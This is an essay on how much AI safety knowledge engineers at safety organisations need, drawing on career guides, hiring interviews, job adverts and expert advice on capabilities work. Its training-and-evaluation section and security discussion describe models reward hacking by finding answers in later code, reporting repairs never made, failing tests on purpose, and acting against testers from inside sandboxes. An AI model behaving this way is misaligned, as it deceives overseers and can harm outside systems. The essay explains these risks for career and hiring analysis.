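# Do engineers who work on AI safety need to know about AI safety?

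## What is the claim, and what counts as safety knowledge?

AI safety is the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Scientists and engineers do the field's technical work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Like software engineers elsewhere, the engineers spend much of their time writing code, keeping large groups of computers running and tracking down faults. People who give career advice in the field therefore have to decide how much an engineer should know about AI safety itself.

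A short passage in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives an answer. The organisation, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, published this career review in 2023 and has updated it since. The passage starts from the remark that knowing about AI safety usually helps a safety researcher, and goes on to make five claims:

- Some engineering roles require little knowledge of AI safety.
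- Even in those roles, knowing the basics will probably help a candidate get hired.
- The basics can help with difficult judgement calls, meaning decisions that no rule settles and on which competent people may differ.
- The basics can help a person avoid doing harm.
- Anyone who wants to identify and do useful work will have to learn about the field eventually.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Safety knowledge might help an engineer get hired without ever changing the code they write, or help them prevent an accident even though no interviewer asked about it. The claims also differ in strength. The claim about hiring is qualified by "probably". The claims about judgement and harm are only about what "can" happen, so a handful of cases would be enough to make them true. The claim about useful work is close to a flat requirement, softened only by the word "eventually".

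80,000 Hours cites no evidence for any of the five and goes straight on to a list of courses and podcasts. Its advice draws largely on Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), alignment being the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Rogers-Smith copied most of his description of the roles from career answers by Rohin Shah, who runs safety work at Google DeepMind. Shah also helped review the 80,000 Hours text, so agreement among the three is closer to one well-informed opinion than to three separate ones. *AGI safety career advice* similarly says that people in engineering-heavy roles can pick up many of the conceptual foundations as they go, though every alignment researcher should eventually learn them. These are all judgements by people who know the field, but none of them compared engineers who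 had learned the basics with engineers who had not.

### Why the field came to need engineers

For much of its history AI safety consisted largely of argument, mathematics and prediction, because the systems that worried people did not exist yet. Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) how this changed after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text and can then write its own. It was not dangerous in the way people feared, but it plausibly already had some of the problems of future systems, and researchers could now run experiments on them. Those experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, which few people in AI safety had the skills to build. The change was less sudden than Jones makes it sound. 80,000 Hours'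 *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) already described safety questions that suited coding experiments, and listed openings on safety teams for software engineers with no background in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Large language models increased the scale of this work. Many of the engineers had to come from outside the field, which was tiny. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on technical approaches to the gravest AI risks in 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536.

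### Contributors and leads

How much a newcomer has to know depends a lot on whether they choose what to work on. A research lead chooses the research questions and directs the projects, while a research contributor carries out research that others direct, often as an engineer. For work with existing AI systems, Rogers-Smith asks for strong programming and moderate knowledge of alignment from a contributor, and for moderate programming and strong knowledge of alignment from a lead. He lists software engineers separately, and lists no alignment knowledge for them. They might build a framework for models too large to fit on one chip, or tidy a codebase so that colleagues can run experiments faster.

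His reason is that a contributor can defer to whoever judged the project worth doing, and adds value mainly by getting it done quickly. He reports that DeepMind was happy to talk to would-be contributors who knew very little about alignment. They only needed to be able to explain something like why systems with quite different final goals might all seek the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. But such contributors have to trust that DeepMind is doing valuable research, and could not lead such research themselves.

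The two roles overlap. A contributor still has to choose how to move a project forward when something unexpected happens, and a lead still has to get things built. DeepMind gave the two roles different job titles, while Anthropic used one title for everybody. Jones mentions a colleague, one of the company's purest researchers, who had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to communicate.

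MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found two separate tracks at the leading AI companies. People on the research track test new safety ideas, and those on the implementation track build the ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The interviewees also described teams that now hand entire software features to AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years, people who open up new lines of research would become more valuable as AI took over more of the routine work. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, so the forecast should be treated with some caution. If it is right, there will be fewer jobs in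 which engineers can leave all the choosing to someone else.

### How a company trains and tests a model

Several technical terms are easiest to explain with one example. Suppose an AI company wants its model to get better at fixing software, and one of the practice tasks is to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same bug as an example.

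The company uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and a training program adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward. The model gets a copy of the website's code, a description of the bug, and tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. When it has finished, a grader sets the reward. Here the grader is a program that tries to log in with an empty password. It awards 1 if the login fails and everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. For qualities that are harder to test, such as whether the new code is readable, the grader may be another language model with a written list of criteria.

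The model makes many attempts at the same bug. Some earn a 1 and some a 0, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt earns the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model does not improve. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, heard that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A training environment consists of the task, its tools and its grader, packaged by a company for reinforcement learning, though some people count the task separately.

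The grader in the example checks whether the tests pass, but the company wants a model that can repair software. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed said a model might find the answer by searching for it, or by opening a later version of the same code in which human programmers had already made the repair. Either would earn the full reward. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment.

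Before editing anything, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. It might write that a certain file handles passwords, and that a later version of the code could contain the answer. People and monitoring programs can read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as the remark about a later version.

After training, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The login bug environment used for training can also be used for an evaluation, but then the score goes to people and isn't used to change the model. Results vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. Anthropic calculates that a model that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Evaluators also have to check the state of the website, because a model can report a repair that it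 never made. A different evaluation might give the model the unrepaired site and test whether it can break in.

The company needs a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. Companies often deliver training environments as containers, which package a program with the system files it needs. A container is not automatically a good sandbox, because someone still has to decide whether programs inside it can reach the internet. If they can, a model training on a repair task may look up the repair online, and a model being tested on breaking into computers may reach strangers' computers. The network setting therefore affects both the quality of the training and the safety of people outside the company.

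### Four things that "knowing about safety" can mean

If a manager says that the infrastructure engineer who maintains these sandboxes knows about safety, that could mean any of four things: she is skilled at machine learning, she knows the safety basics, she understands the risks of her own component in detail, or she cares about AI risk. Any one of these could be true without the other three.

An engineer with machine learning skill can write a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch and can tell from a graph of rewards that a training run has gone wrong. Neither requires a view on how AI might cause a catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler wanted to work on safety and prepared for about six weeks in 2018 by studying machine learning. He read some 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning and rebuilt the main algorithms, and OpenAI's safety team then hired him.

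The engineer could instead know the safety basics: in outline, how AI systems could cause serious harm, the main approaches to preventing it, and why researchers disagree about them. She can explain how a system might pursue aims that nobody intended, and how people might misuse one that works perfectly. She knows that some researchers study the inner workings of models while others look for ways to contain a model that may be unsafe. She also knows that the disagreement runs deep. Rogers-Smith writes that most alignment researchers consider most of the work outside their own somewhere between useless and harmful. She may have learned all this in an evening course, found the arguments unconvincing, and never trained a model. She may also not know that her own sandboxes have an open connection.

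An engineer who knows her component in detail would know about the connection, which setting controls it, and which records would show a model using it. She would also know whether the copies of code inside the sandbox include the later versions with the answers. She might have learned these habits while keeping intruders out of a bank's payment system, and she might think AI safety is someone else's job.

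Mission alignment is an employee's concern about AI risk, which is distinct from knowledge of it. An engineer may have left a better-paid job because AI frightens her, and still leave a network open because nobody told her that a model might use it. Recruiters do not always separate the two. Jones's list of traits common among Anthropic's engineers combines caring about AI safety and thinking a lot about it in one item, and lists ease in reading machine learning papers as another. The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours lists an interest in working on AI safety among the qualifications for software engineers, but does not mention knowledge of it. In 2022 the organisation added a note that newcomers need less safety knowledge than the guide implies.

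80,000 Hours makes its claims about the basics, but some of the benefits it names could come from one of the other three. In hiring, for example, an interviewer who asks a candidate for her thoughts on AI and the future, as Jones does in his informal test, will hear concern and knowledge mixed together.

Judgement calls depend more directly on the basics. In discussing the career's downsides, 80,000 Hours uses the phrase for decisions about whether one's work is beneficial at all, including whether to take a job that makes AI more capable. People in the field disagree about taking such jobs. To weigh the decision, the sandbox engineer needs to understand roughly how AI could do damage and what the disagreement is about, which skill with containers doesn't teach.

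The engineer could cause harm by working on a project that makes the world more dangerous, or by misconfiguring the network on an excellent project. The basics of AI safety are relevant to her choice of project. To avoid the misconfiguration, she mostly needs to know her own component. The basics can help there only indirectly, by giving her a reason to ask what a model could do with an open connection. General knowledge could plausibly lead to a safer sandbox in this way, but 80,000 Hours does not spell this out.

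Rogers-Smith worries that people, even on safety teams, can get stuck on research that sounds helpful but has no path to making AI safer. He recommends that they keep developing their own view of the problem. An engineer who carries out other people's projects can rely on a good research lead's view for quite a long time, but she needs her own when she starts choosing projects or has to decide which lead to work for.

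## Which engineering roles need little safety knowledge?

Job adverts can help show which engineering roles require little knowledge of AI safety. Employers tend to list more skills than they expect any one person to have, so leaving a skill out suggests that the job doesn't require it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how much danger they pose, advertised for an engineer to build the platform on which it runs its evaluations. The skills METR wants in *Senior Software Engineer* include even experience connecting software to Slack, an office chat program, but not knowledge of AI safety, so the role probably doesn't require it.

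### What ten adverts ask for

The table below compares that advert with nine others. Three are also from METR, all from 2026: *Platform Engineer, Application Security*; *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*; and *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Three are from Apollo Research: *Security Engineer* (2026); *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2025); and *Evals Software Engineer* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others and can evade their oversight. The last three are from Anthropic, whose Safeguards teams build systems that detect harmful uses of its models: *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards*; *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*; and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

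These ten job postings range from security to directing research, to show how much requirements vary. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each requirement is. All come from three employers. None are from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or from teams that do capabilities work (making AI systems better at tasks). Five are the employers' own pages, and five are copies on job boards. Anthropic's pages are undated but were online in January 2026.

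| Role | Safety knowledge asked for | Concern about AI risk asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, security engineer | None; a formal safety research background is "explicitly not required" | None listed |
| Apollo Research, backend software engineer | None | Interest in AI safety is a bonus |
| Apollo Research, evaluations software engineer | None | Interest in AI safety is a bonus |
| METR, senior software engineer | None | None listed |
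| METR, application security engineer | None; familiarity with AI security research is nice to have | None listed |
| METR, evaluation execution | None; understanding of research ideas and priorities is nice to have | None listed |
| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer, Safeguards | None | Caring deeply about AI safety |
| Anthropic, machine learning engineer, Safeguards | Four years' experience, preferably with a focus on AI safety; skill in building safe systems, such as detectors of anomalies | Caring about long-term implications of the work |
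| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist, alignment | Some familiarity with technical safety research | Caring about the impacts of AI |
| METR, research staff and research stream lead | Strong knowledge of the relevant research; the lead must also set an agenda | None listed, but candidates must understand how projects serve METR's mission |

Seven of the ten employers' lists of requirements do not include safety knowledge, which is enough to support the claim that some engineering roles need little of it. The two right-hand columns show that requirements for knowledge vary with the job, while requirements for concern vary mostly with the employer. Anthropic asks for concern even from the engineer who keeps its classifiers fast, while METR does not list it even for the person who will lead a research stream.

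Engineers can know a lot about AI safety without a formal background in it, so an employer that doesn't require the background may still want the knowledge. In a 2026 hiring post that covered product engineering, security and research on monitoring AI agents, Apollo Research stated that candidates need no formal AI safety background. In its advert for test designers, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo welcomes self-taught candidates and asks for no formal background or industry experience, but it lists experience of empirical research related to scheming. Apollo goes further only in the security advert, where it tells candidates that it would rather teach safety to a security engineer than security to a safety researcher.

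"Interest in AI safety" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the candidate worries about AI or that she reads about AI safety in her free time. The table counts it as concern, but an interviewer might well look for both.

Apollo's advice on preparing for interviews is a further clue to what the work involves. Apollo suggests that applicants for security engineering roles build simple monitors for coding agents and run them on their own agents' activity. It suggests that applicants for software engineering roles on its evaluations team try Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations. Both exercises help applicants learn the tools, and neither requires an opinion on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

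### Why some engineering work needs more safety knowledge

**Infrastructure and tooling.** The platform engineer at METR and the backend engineer at Apollo Research can rely on the safety knowledge of the researchers who work alongside them and use what they build. Suppose the backend engineer writes a program that stores the transcripts of thousands of evaluation runs, and it silently drops the longest ones. She doesn't need to know why long transcripts matter for safety, because a researcher who does will soon notice that they're missing. Apollo also wants this engineer to build a service that watches the company's own coding agents and flags undesired behaviour. Deciding what counts as undesired takes safety knowledge, but the engineer can ask the scientists who will use the service.

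Many of the skills transfer from other industries. Anthropic looks for infrastructure engineers who have worked on fraud detection or content moderation, where systems must also check many requests quickly and keep working when parts fail.

**Security.** Borrowing works less well for a security engineer. If the sandbox engineer from the previous section leaves a network connection open, researchers are unlikely to complain, because it makes it easier to install software and run experiments. Apollo Research acknowledges this tension when it asks for sandbox improvements that reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible. The engineer therefore has to look for security problems herself. This mostly takes ordinary security skills, such as giving each program as few permissions as possible, keeping records, and thinking through how a determined intruder would proceed.

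A career in banking would not have taught her that at these organisations the intruder may be the model inside the sandbox. METR tells applicants to expect pressure from "external actors and internal agents". It wants them to build the barriers around early versions of unreleased models, which write and run their own code on tasks lasting several days. The idea that a model may act against the people testing it is one of the safety basics. A good security engineer could grasp it in an afternoon and then apply methods she already knows, which is probably why both employers are content to teach it after hiring.

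**Evaluations and training environments.** An engineer who runs evaluations has to interpret the results as well as produce them. If a model scores zero on a task, it may be incapable of the task, a tool may have crashed, or the model may have guessed that it was being tested and failed on purpose. Any careful engineer can find a crash in the logs, but she will only look for deliberate failure if she knows that models might do this.

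METR's advert for evaluation execution shows the same mixture. It requires strong engineering, speed and close attention to detail, including spotting bugs in transcripts, and lists understanding research as only nice to have. Yet the duties include writing up conclusions for regulators and having "great takes on what matters for risk", which is hard to do without basic safety knowledge. METR may expect people to learn this from colleagues. An older METR advert, titled *Senior Software Engineer* like the platform job, combined infrastructure with writing evaluation tasks and listed no safety knowledge for either.

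None of the ten adverts is for building training environments, but the work is similar and the stakes are arguably higher. In the login example from the previous section, whoever writes the grader has to know how to test a website and also anticipate reward hacking. That takes detailed knowledge of one component. This knowledge overlaps with the safety basics, because a model that passes the grader without doing what the grader's author wanted is a small example of a system pursuing an aim that nobody intended.

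**Research engineering.** Anthropic's three adverts share a template, so differences between them probably reflect the jobs more than differences between employers' adverts would. The infrastructure engineer runs the classifiers, which are models that sort requests or answers into harmless and harmful. The machine learning engineer trains those classifiers, and so has to recognise abuse in data. The alignment engineer may have to train a language model to defeat Anthropic's safety techniques and then measure how well it succeeds. It is hard to make such a model realistic without some idea of what researchers fear a model might do. Anthropic asks that engineer for "some familiarity" with technical safety research, which is well short of expertise.

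Little separates these engineers from researchers. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers, and that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. Evidently, people who are strong enough in other ways can learn even a central part of the job after being hired.

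A research lead can't rely on someone else's safety knowledge. METR wants someone to run a research stream on whether a model that could cause a catastrophe would be likely to do so. The field has no settled method for finding out, and METR describes the aim as developing one. The lead has to know what others have tried, notice subtle flaws in it, and ask whether results on today's models will hold for future ones. Writing good software matters less in this role, and METR tells narrowly focused researchers not to expect much of it.

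Employers don't ask for more safety knowledge where an engineer could do more damage. METR asks for deep knowledge of research from its research lead and none from its application security engineer. Yet a mistake by the security engineer could let an unreleased model reach other people's computers, whereas a research lead who chooses the wrong question may only waste a year. METR's requirements make sense if skill with permissions and networks prevents accidents, but less sense if accidents happen because nobody considered what the model might do.

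### What hiring managers told interviewers

Three sets of interviews give some idea of what employers think beyond what they write in job adverts. All three come from organisations that train people for the field and so have a stake in the answers.

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between half an hour and two hours. The team sorted safety researchers into three loose types. Connectors develop new ideas about what might go wrong and how to study it. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers understand enough of the technical work to follow it, but are most useful for managing people and projects.

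Most organisations wanted Iterators, who were also much easier to find outside the field than Connectors. yams and colleagues concluded that hiring a Connector from the general population is "nearly impossible", because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. Iterators had almost always proved themselves elsewhere first, often as engineers. Someone with technical ability and an interest in safety could become useful fairly quickly if given a problem and supportive colleagues. Early on, they might be content to work on something just because they had heard it was useful.

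That is close to the division between contributors and leads. However, the same report estimated that an Iterator from outside could need six months or more of extra training, because the work demands deep knowledge of the domain. It did not break this down into machine learning and AI safety. The adverts suggest that machine learning is the larger part, but that is a guess.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, commented that the report undervalued research engineers. The commenter wrote that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard engineering problems. Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a weakness in the method because the answers only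 describe vacancies, and a field can also need work that no organisation is hiring for.

From the 23 interviews described in the previous section, held in late 2025, MATS found that the most pressing shortage was of senior people who could supervise others, so employers looked for people who needed little supervision. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, and MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field.

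Frontier AI companies largely use their existing engineers to turn safety ideas into parts of a working product, because these engineers already understand the company's systems and standards. According to MATS, this work requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and nobody can study it outside such a company. Outsiders from training fellowships have a better chance in research roles, where strong mission alignment or specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, can help them.

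So some of the engineers who put safety measures into widely used models were picked because they knew the code. They may also know a lot about AI safety, but they did not necessarily need to in order to be picked. This is probably the best evidence that little safety knowledge can be enough for a job that directly affects safety, although MATS gives no numbers for this pattern.

MATS also heard that AI tools make engineering experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed and correct it, while junior ones often accept it, and their colleagues later have to rewrite it. Noticing bad design takes knowledge of software, but nothing specific to AI safety. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed this, but had the impression that the three types remained useful and that the emphasis was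 shifting.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, spoke with more than ten hiring managers from organisations that do technical research, policy work and communications. It does not describe how it chose them or what it asked. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They accepted a strong record on similar projects elsewhere in place of years of experience in AI safety, which few people have.

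BlueDot turned the interviews into composite profiles of the people employers want. Its engineer makes sound decisions about complex systems, has shipped good code under pressure, and can turn vague requirements into something that works. The profile contains nothing about AI safety. Its communications lead, however, has "engaged seriously with AI safety" and may already have produced material about it. An engineer can apparently be hired to work on AI safety before learning about it, whereas a communications lead has to know the subject to explain it to the public.

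### Why employers want concern without expertise

BlueDot concluded that candidates for all roles, including engineering, need to care about the mission. Employers wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters and who, ideally, had made career choices to match. Employers can be strict about this mission alignment even when they require little safety knowledge.

Andy Jones's 2021 post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, is more ambivalent. Jones wrote that Anthropic had only two firm requirements for engineers, that they be great at software engineering and easy to get on with. Caring and thinking a lot about AI safety was on his list of nice-to-haves, and several of his colleagues had only one item on that list or none. Yet he described the shortage as one of "aligned" engineering talent. He also suggested that an engineer should be able to add a feature to a major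 machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work, and should have a nuanced and well-thought-out answer when asked about AI and the future.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Jones described the people who already worked at one company in 2021, while BlueDot reported what several small organisations look for. Anthropic's infrastructure advert now lists caring deeply about AI safety alongside skill in Python. This looks stricter than Jones's post, but the advertised job is on a safety team, while Jones described engineers in general.

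Neither test measures only concern, because answering either well also requires knowing some of the basics. This fits 80,000 Hours' claim about hiring. BlueDot says employers treat its introductory course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an obvious interest in employers seeing the course this way. If BlueDot is right, finishing the course helps candidates because it takes effort, and a candidate who soon forgot the content might benefit almost as much.

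#### The case for asking

Pay can't be the whole reason why employers ask for concern about AI safety. BlueDot's explanation is mainly about money. The organisations it spoke to had fewer than 50 people and could not match the salaries at large technology companies, so they wanted employees with some other reason to join. That must be true of some employers, but it doesn't fit the adverts in the table very well. METR offers its application security engineer between $328,000 and $579,000 a year, and the nonprofit's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with the top AI companies. Anthropic offers its Safeguards infrastructure engineer between $320,000 and $405,000 plus equity. The two salary ranges overlap, but only Anthropic lists concern about AI safety.

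The difficulty of supervision is a better reason to hire engineers who share their employer's goals. A small organisation with few senior people cannot check most of an engineer's decisions, and a specification never covers everything. The engineer decides whether to spend another day testing the sandbox, and whether to mention an odd line in a log that is not her responsibility. If she wants the same outcome as her employer, the employer has less need to watch her. MATS's finding that organisations hire people who need minimal supervision strengthens this argument. Unlike the argument from pay, it also applies to a rich company, as long as the work moves faster than managers can follow.

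Anthropic has a further reason, which is that people who share a purpose can act quickly together. Its careers page lists putting the mission first as one of its principles, and the company describes the mission as the final arbiter in its decisions. It seems plausible that a shared purpose helps when two teams disagree over priorities. It helps less when people share the purpose but disagree about what serves it, which is common in AI safety.

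#### The case against asking

Employers that require knowledge of AI safety lose good engineers. Someone who has spent ten years isolating untrusted code may never have thought about AI risk, and may find a question about the future of AI off-putting or slightly absurd. METR and Apollo evidently want to attract such people. Apollo's security advert says a cover letter, where applicants usually explain their motivation, is "neither required nor encouraged". Apollo judges candidates by a take-home test of two to three hours, three technical interviews and a conversation with the chief executive.

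These employers may care more about whether candidates are concerned about AI safety than their adverts suggest. METR's hiring process can include interviews about behaviour and a trial of about two days in the office, which gives colleagues plenty of time to find out whether a candidate cares. Apollo's chief executive could ask about this concern in the final interview. Still, leaving it out of an advert makes it easier for unconcerned people to apply.

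Questions of this kind may also fail to measure concern. A commenter on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* objected that Jones's question rewards people who speak well and sound thoughtful, which has little to do with engineering. The commenter argued that other technology companies are good at turning away people who talk well and code badly, so an employer that rewards talk will attract the people they reject. Candidates could also rehearse once the question was public. Jones replied that he meant the question only as a test for engineers to apply to themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic interviews people. His reply answers the objection to his own post, but the objection would still apply to any employer that uses such a question to choose between candidates, though a strict coding test alongside it would keep out people who speak well but can't code.

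A subtler worry is that people who pass the same screen will think alike. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the community's forums, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI and goes on to build language models at a technology company. She could easily explain why the work matters. An engineer who came to AI out of concern about present-day harms, such as those that AI ethics researchers document, might care just as much but give an answer the interviewer likes less.

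*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, draws on this study to warn about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that, in research, people worried about existential risk from AI escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

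None of this is evidence about what happens when a company hires an infrastructure engineer. People who share a concern can still have the deep disagreements that Rogers-Smith described. The greater risk is that people who agree on the premises will argue only about what follows from them, and nobody will ask whether a safety project is needed at all.

Hiring through references may narrow the range of opinion more than any question about motivation does. MATS found in 2025 that employers gave the most weight to whether a candidate had worked directly with someone whose judgement they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. This is a sensible way to avoid hiring mistakes, but it favours people who already have contacts in the field, and an experienced engineer from a bank cannot get such a reference. In 2024, some growing organisations told yams and colleagues that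 for management roles they preferred someone with good social skills and some familiarity with AI safety to someone with strong opinions on strategy, who might be less cooperative. At those organisations, knowing the subject well enough to disagree with the leadership could count against a candidate.

#### Whether the screen works

Both sides of this argument depend on whether engineers who care about AI risk do better or safer work than equally skilled engineers who don't. Job adverts can't show this, because employers write them before anyone has done the job. Hiring managers have seen how the people they hired performed, but not the people they rejected, and neither MATS nor BlueDot followed engineers after they were hired. These sources also can't show whether knowing the safety basics leads to better or safer work.

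An employer could begin to find out which roles need little safety knowledge. METR and Apollo already measure candidates' engineering skill with practical tests. They would also need to record what each new engineer knew about AI safety and how much she cared about it, then track her errors, near misses and the problems she raised before anyone else noticed them. Serious errors are rare, so even a large employer would need years to gather enough cases. Anthropic would also have few unconcerned engineers to compare with the rest if its screening for concern about AI safety works.

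## Does safety knowledge help an engineer judge whether a job or project does harm?

An employer may not need an engineer to know anything about AI safety, but the engineer might need that knowledge to decide whether to take the job. If she wants to avoid making AI more dangerous, she may also have to decide whether to work on a particular project, and whether to publish or release the result. If she comes to think the company is being reckless, she will have to decide whether to object or leave.

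Most of these decisions involve capabilities work, which can do harm by speeding up progress and leaving less time to learn how to make AI safe. In a guide for software engineers, 80,000 Hours warns that they could accidentally increase the risks from AI by speeding up the field. The experts it consulted thought most non-safety projects were unlikely to do harm, but 80,000 Hours says it isn't sure which projects to avoid, so the guide doesn't show engineers how to recognise a harmful one.

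### What eleven experts advised

By mid-2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. It chose the people it thought were best informed, and knew that their views varied. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* reproduces their answers in full. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it also prevents readers from knowing which of them work for AI companies.

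Experts 3 and 5 came closest to telling people to refuse. Both fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will destroy humanity if it arrives before anyone knows how to control its aims. Expert 3 imagines a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to experiment on, or 10 years with one. If humanity survived only five years after inventing AGI, researchers could solve half the problem in that time. The other half would take 10 years of work beforehand, so an advance that brings AGI closer may leave them too little time.

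Expert 5 objects most to spreading capabilities, whether by publishing methods, releasing code or publicizing results that draw more people and money into the field. Neither expert rules out all work in AI. Expert 3 would tolerate capabilities research by a private team that understands the dangers and can hold back an unsafe system. Expert 5 suggests working for a company that doesn't push the limits of the technology and keeps its research private.

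Expert 9 argued that a few very able people account for much of the progress in AI, so each one who chooses safety over capabilities helps both by slowing capabilities and by speeding up safety. Expert 7 advised scepticism by default, with exceptions for work that has some other large benefit.

Experts 1, 4 and 10 were more willing to recommend capabilities roles as a way to learn. Expert 1 thought that what a junior engineer learns probably does more good than her contribution to capabilities does harm. Expert 1's exceptions were mostly senior roles, such as raising money for an AI company or generating excitement about its results, which speed up the field and teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 10 thought that one engineer's effect on progress is usually small and easy to outweigh. Expert 4 listed considerations of similar size on both sides, and would support taking a role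 for the skills only if the person guarded against gradually losing her concern about AI risk.

Expert 11 cared most about whether the first few companies to build transformative AI will be able to deal with each other and the public in good faith. In this expert's view, someone who improves those relations can justify a capabilities job at a large company, but someone who can't tell whether she is improving them should avoid all capabilities research. Judging that requires understanding people and companies, and a course on AI safety would teach little about either.

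Three of the experts doubted that the distinction between safety and capabilities is a good guide to action. Expert 2 thought that a complete solution to safety would include areas that also advance capabilities. Expert 8 argued that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, for example if it hides early signs of a problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Expert 6 thought that knowing a project is called "capabilities" does little to help someone judge whether it is good or bad.

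Work that makes AI safer is hard to separate from work that speeds up its development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine the reward. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) describes it as widely considered an alignment technique. The technique helps people control models, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, because models that do what people want are more useful.

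### One decision worked through

Expert 6 offers the most practical method, which is to ask six questions about a piece of capabilities work:

- **Timelines:** does it bring AGI closer?
- **Acceleration:** does it encourage other people to invest in such work, or to spend more on training large models?
- **Takeoff speed:** does it make AI's growth around the time of AGI faster or slower?
- **Misalignment risk:** does it make AI more likely to pursue aims that nobody intended?
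- **Alignment research:** does it make new research on alignment possible?
- **Use and disclosure:** how will people use the work, and how much of it will outsiders see?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a way to train large language models to the same standard with 20% less computing power. The same budget now buys 25% more training (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Her manager lets her decide whether to publish the method.

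Skill in machine learning is most of what she needs to judge whether her method would bring AGI closer. Expert 6 thinks the work most likely to do so is work that makes training large models with an understanding of the world more efficient, and her method does this. The method would matter less if it worked only on today's chips, which she can test. It would also matter less if other companies were about to find it. If the nearest rival is three months behind, publishing saves that rival at most three months. But companies often keep their training methods secret, so she can only guess how far behind they are.

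Other people's reactions are harder to predict. News of cheaper training might attract new competitors or lead investors to pay for larger models. Expert 6 points out that some capabilities work also prompts people to study alignment, perhaps depending on how the researchers present it. Knowing the safety basics would help the engineer remember to consider these reactions, but wouldn't help her predict which to expect.

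Without some knowledge of AI safety, she probably wouldn't think to ask about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Expert 6 argues that if companies spend heavily on training now, they will have less room to increase their spending suddenly when AGI is near. That would give the world more time to study models that are almost AGI, and institutions more time to adapt. Publishing might help if it led companies to spend more today. If they kept their budgets the same and got better models, publishing would bring AGI closer without that benefit. Even an expert would struggle to say which is more likely.

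Basic safety knowledge matters most for judging misalignment risk. Training an existing model to follow instructions makes it more useful without teaching it much more about the world. The engineer's method, by contrast, makes it cheaper to give a model a better understanding of the world, which Expert 6 says is generally seen as a key driver of misalignment risk. This is a reason not to publish the method, and an engineer who had never heard of misalignment would miss it.

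But cheaper training could also help alignment researchers at universities who can't afford to train large models. Some alignment methods only work with capable models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. Other research, including theory and much of the work on how models function internally, doesn't depend much on more capable models. The engineer could ask a few alignment researchers whether they would use her method, but she would have to know enough to choose whom to ask.

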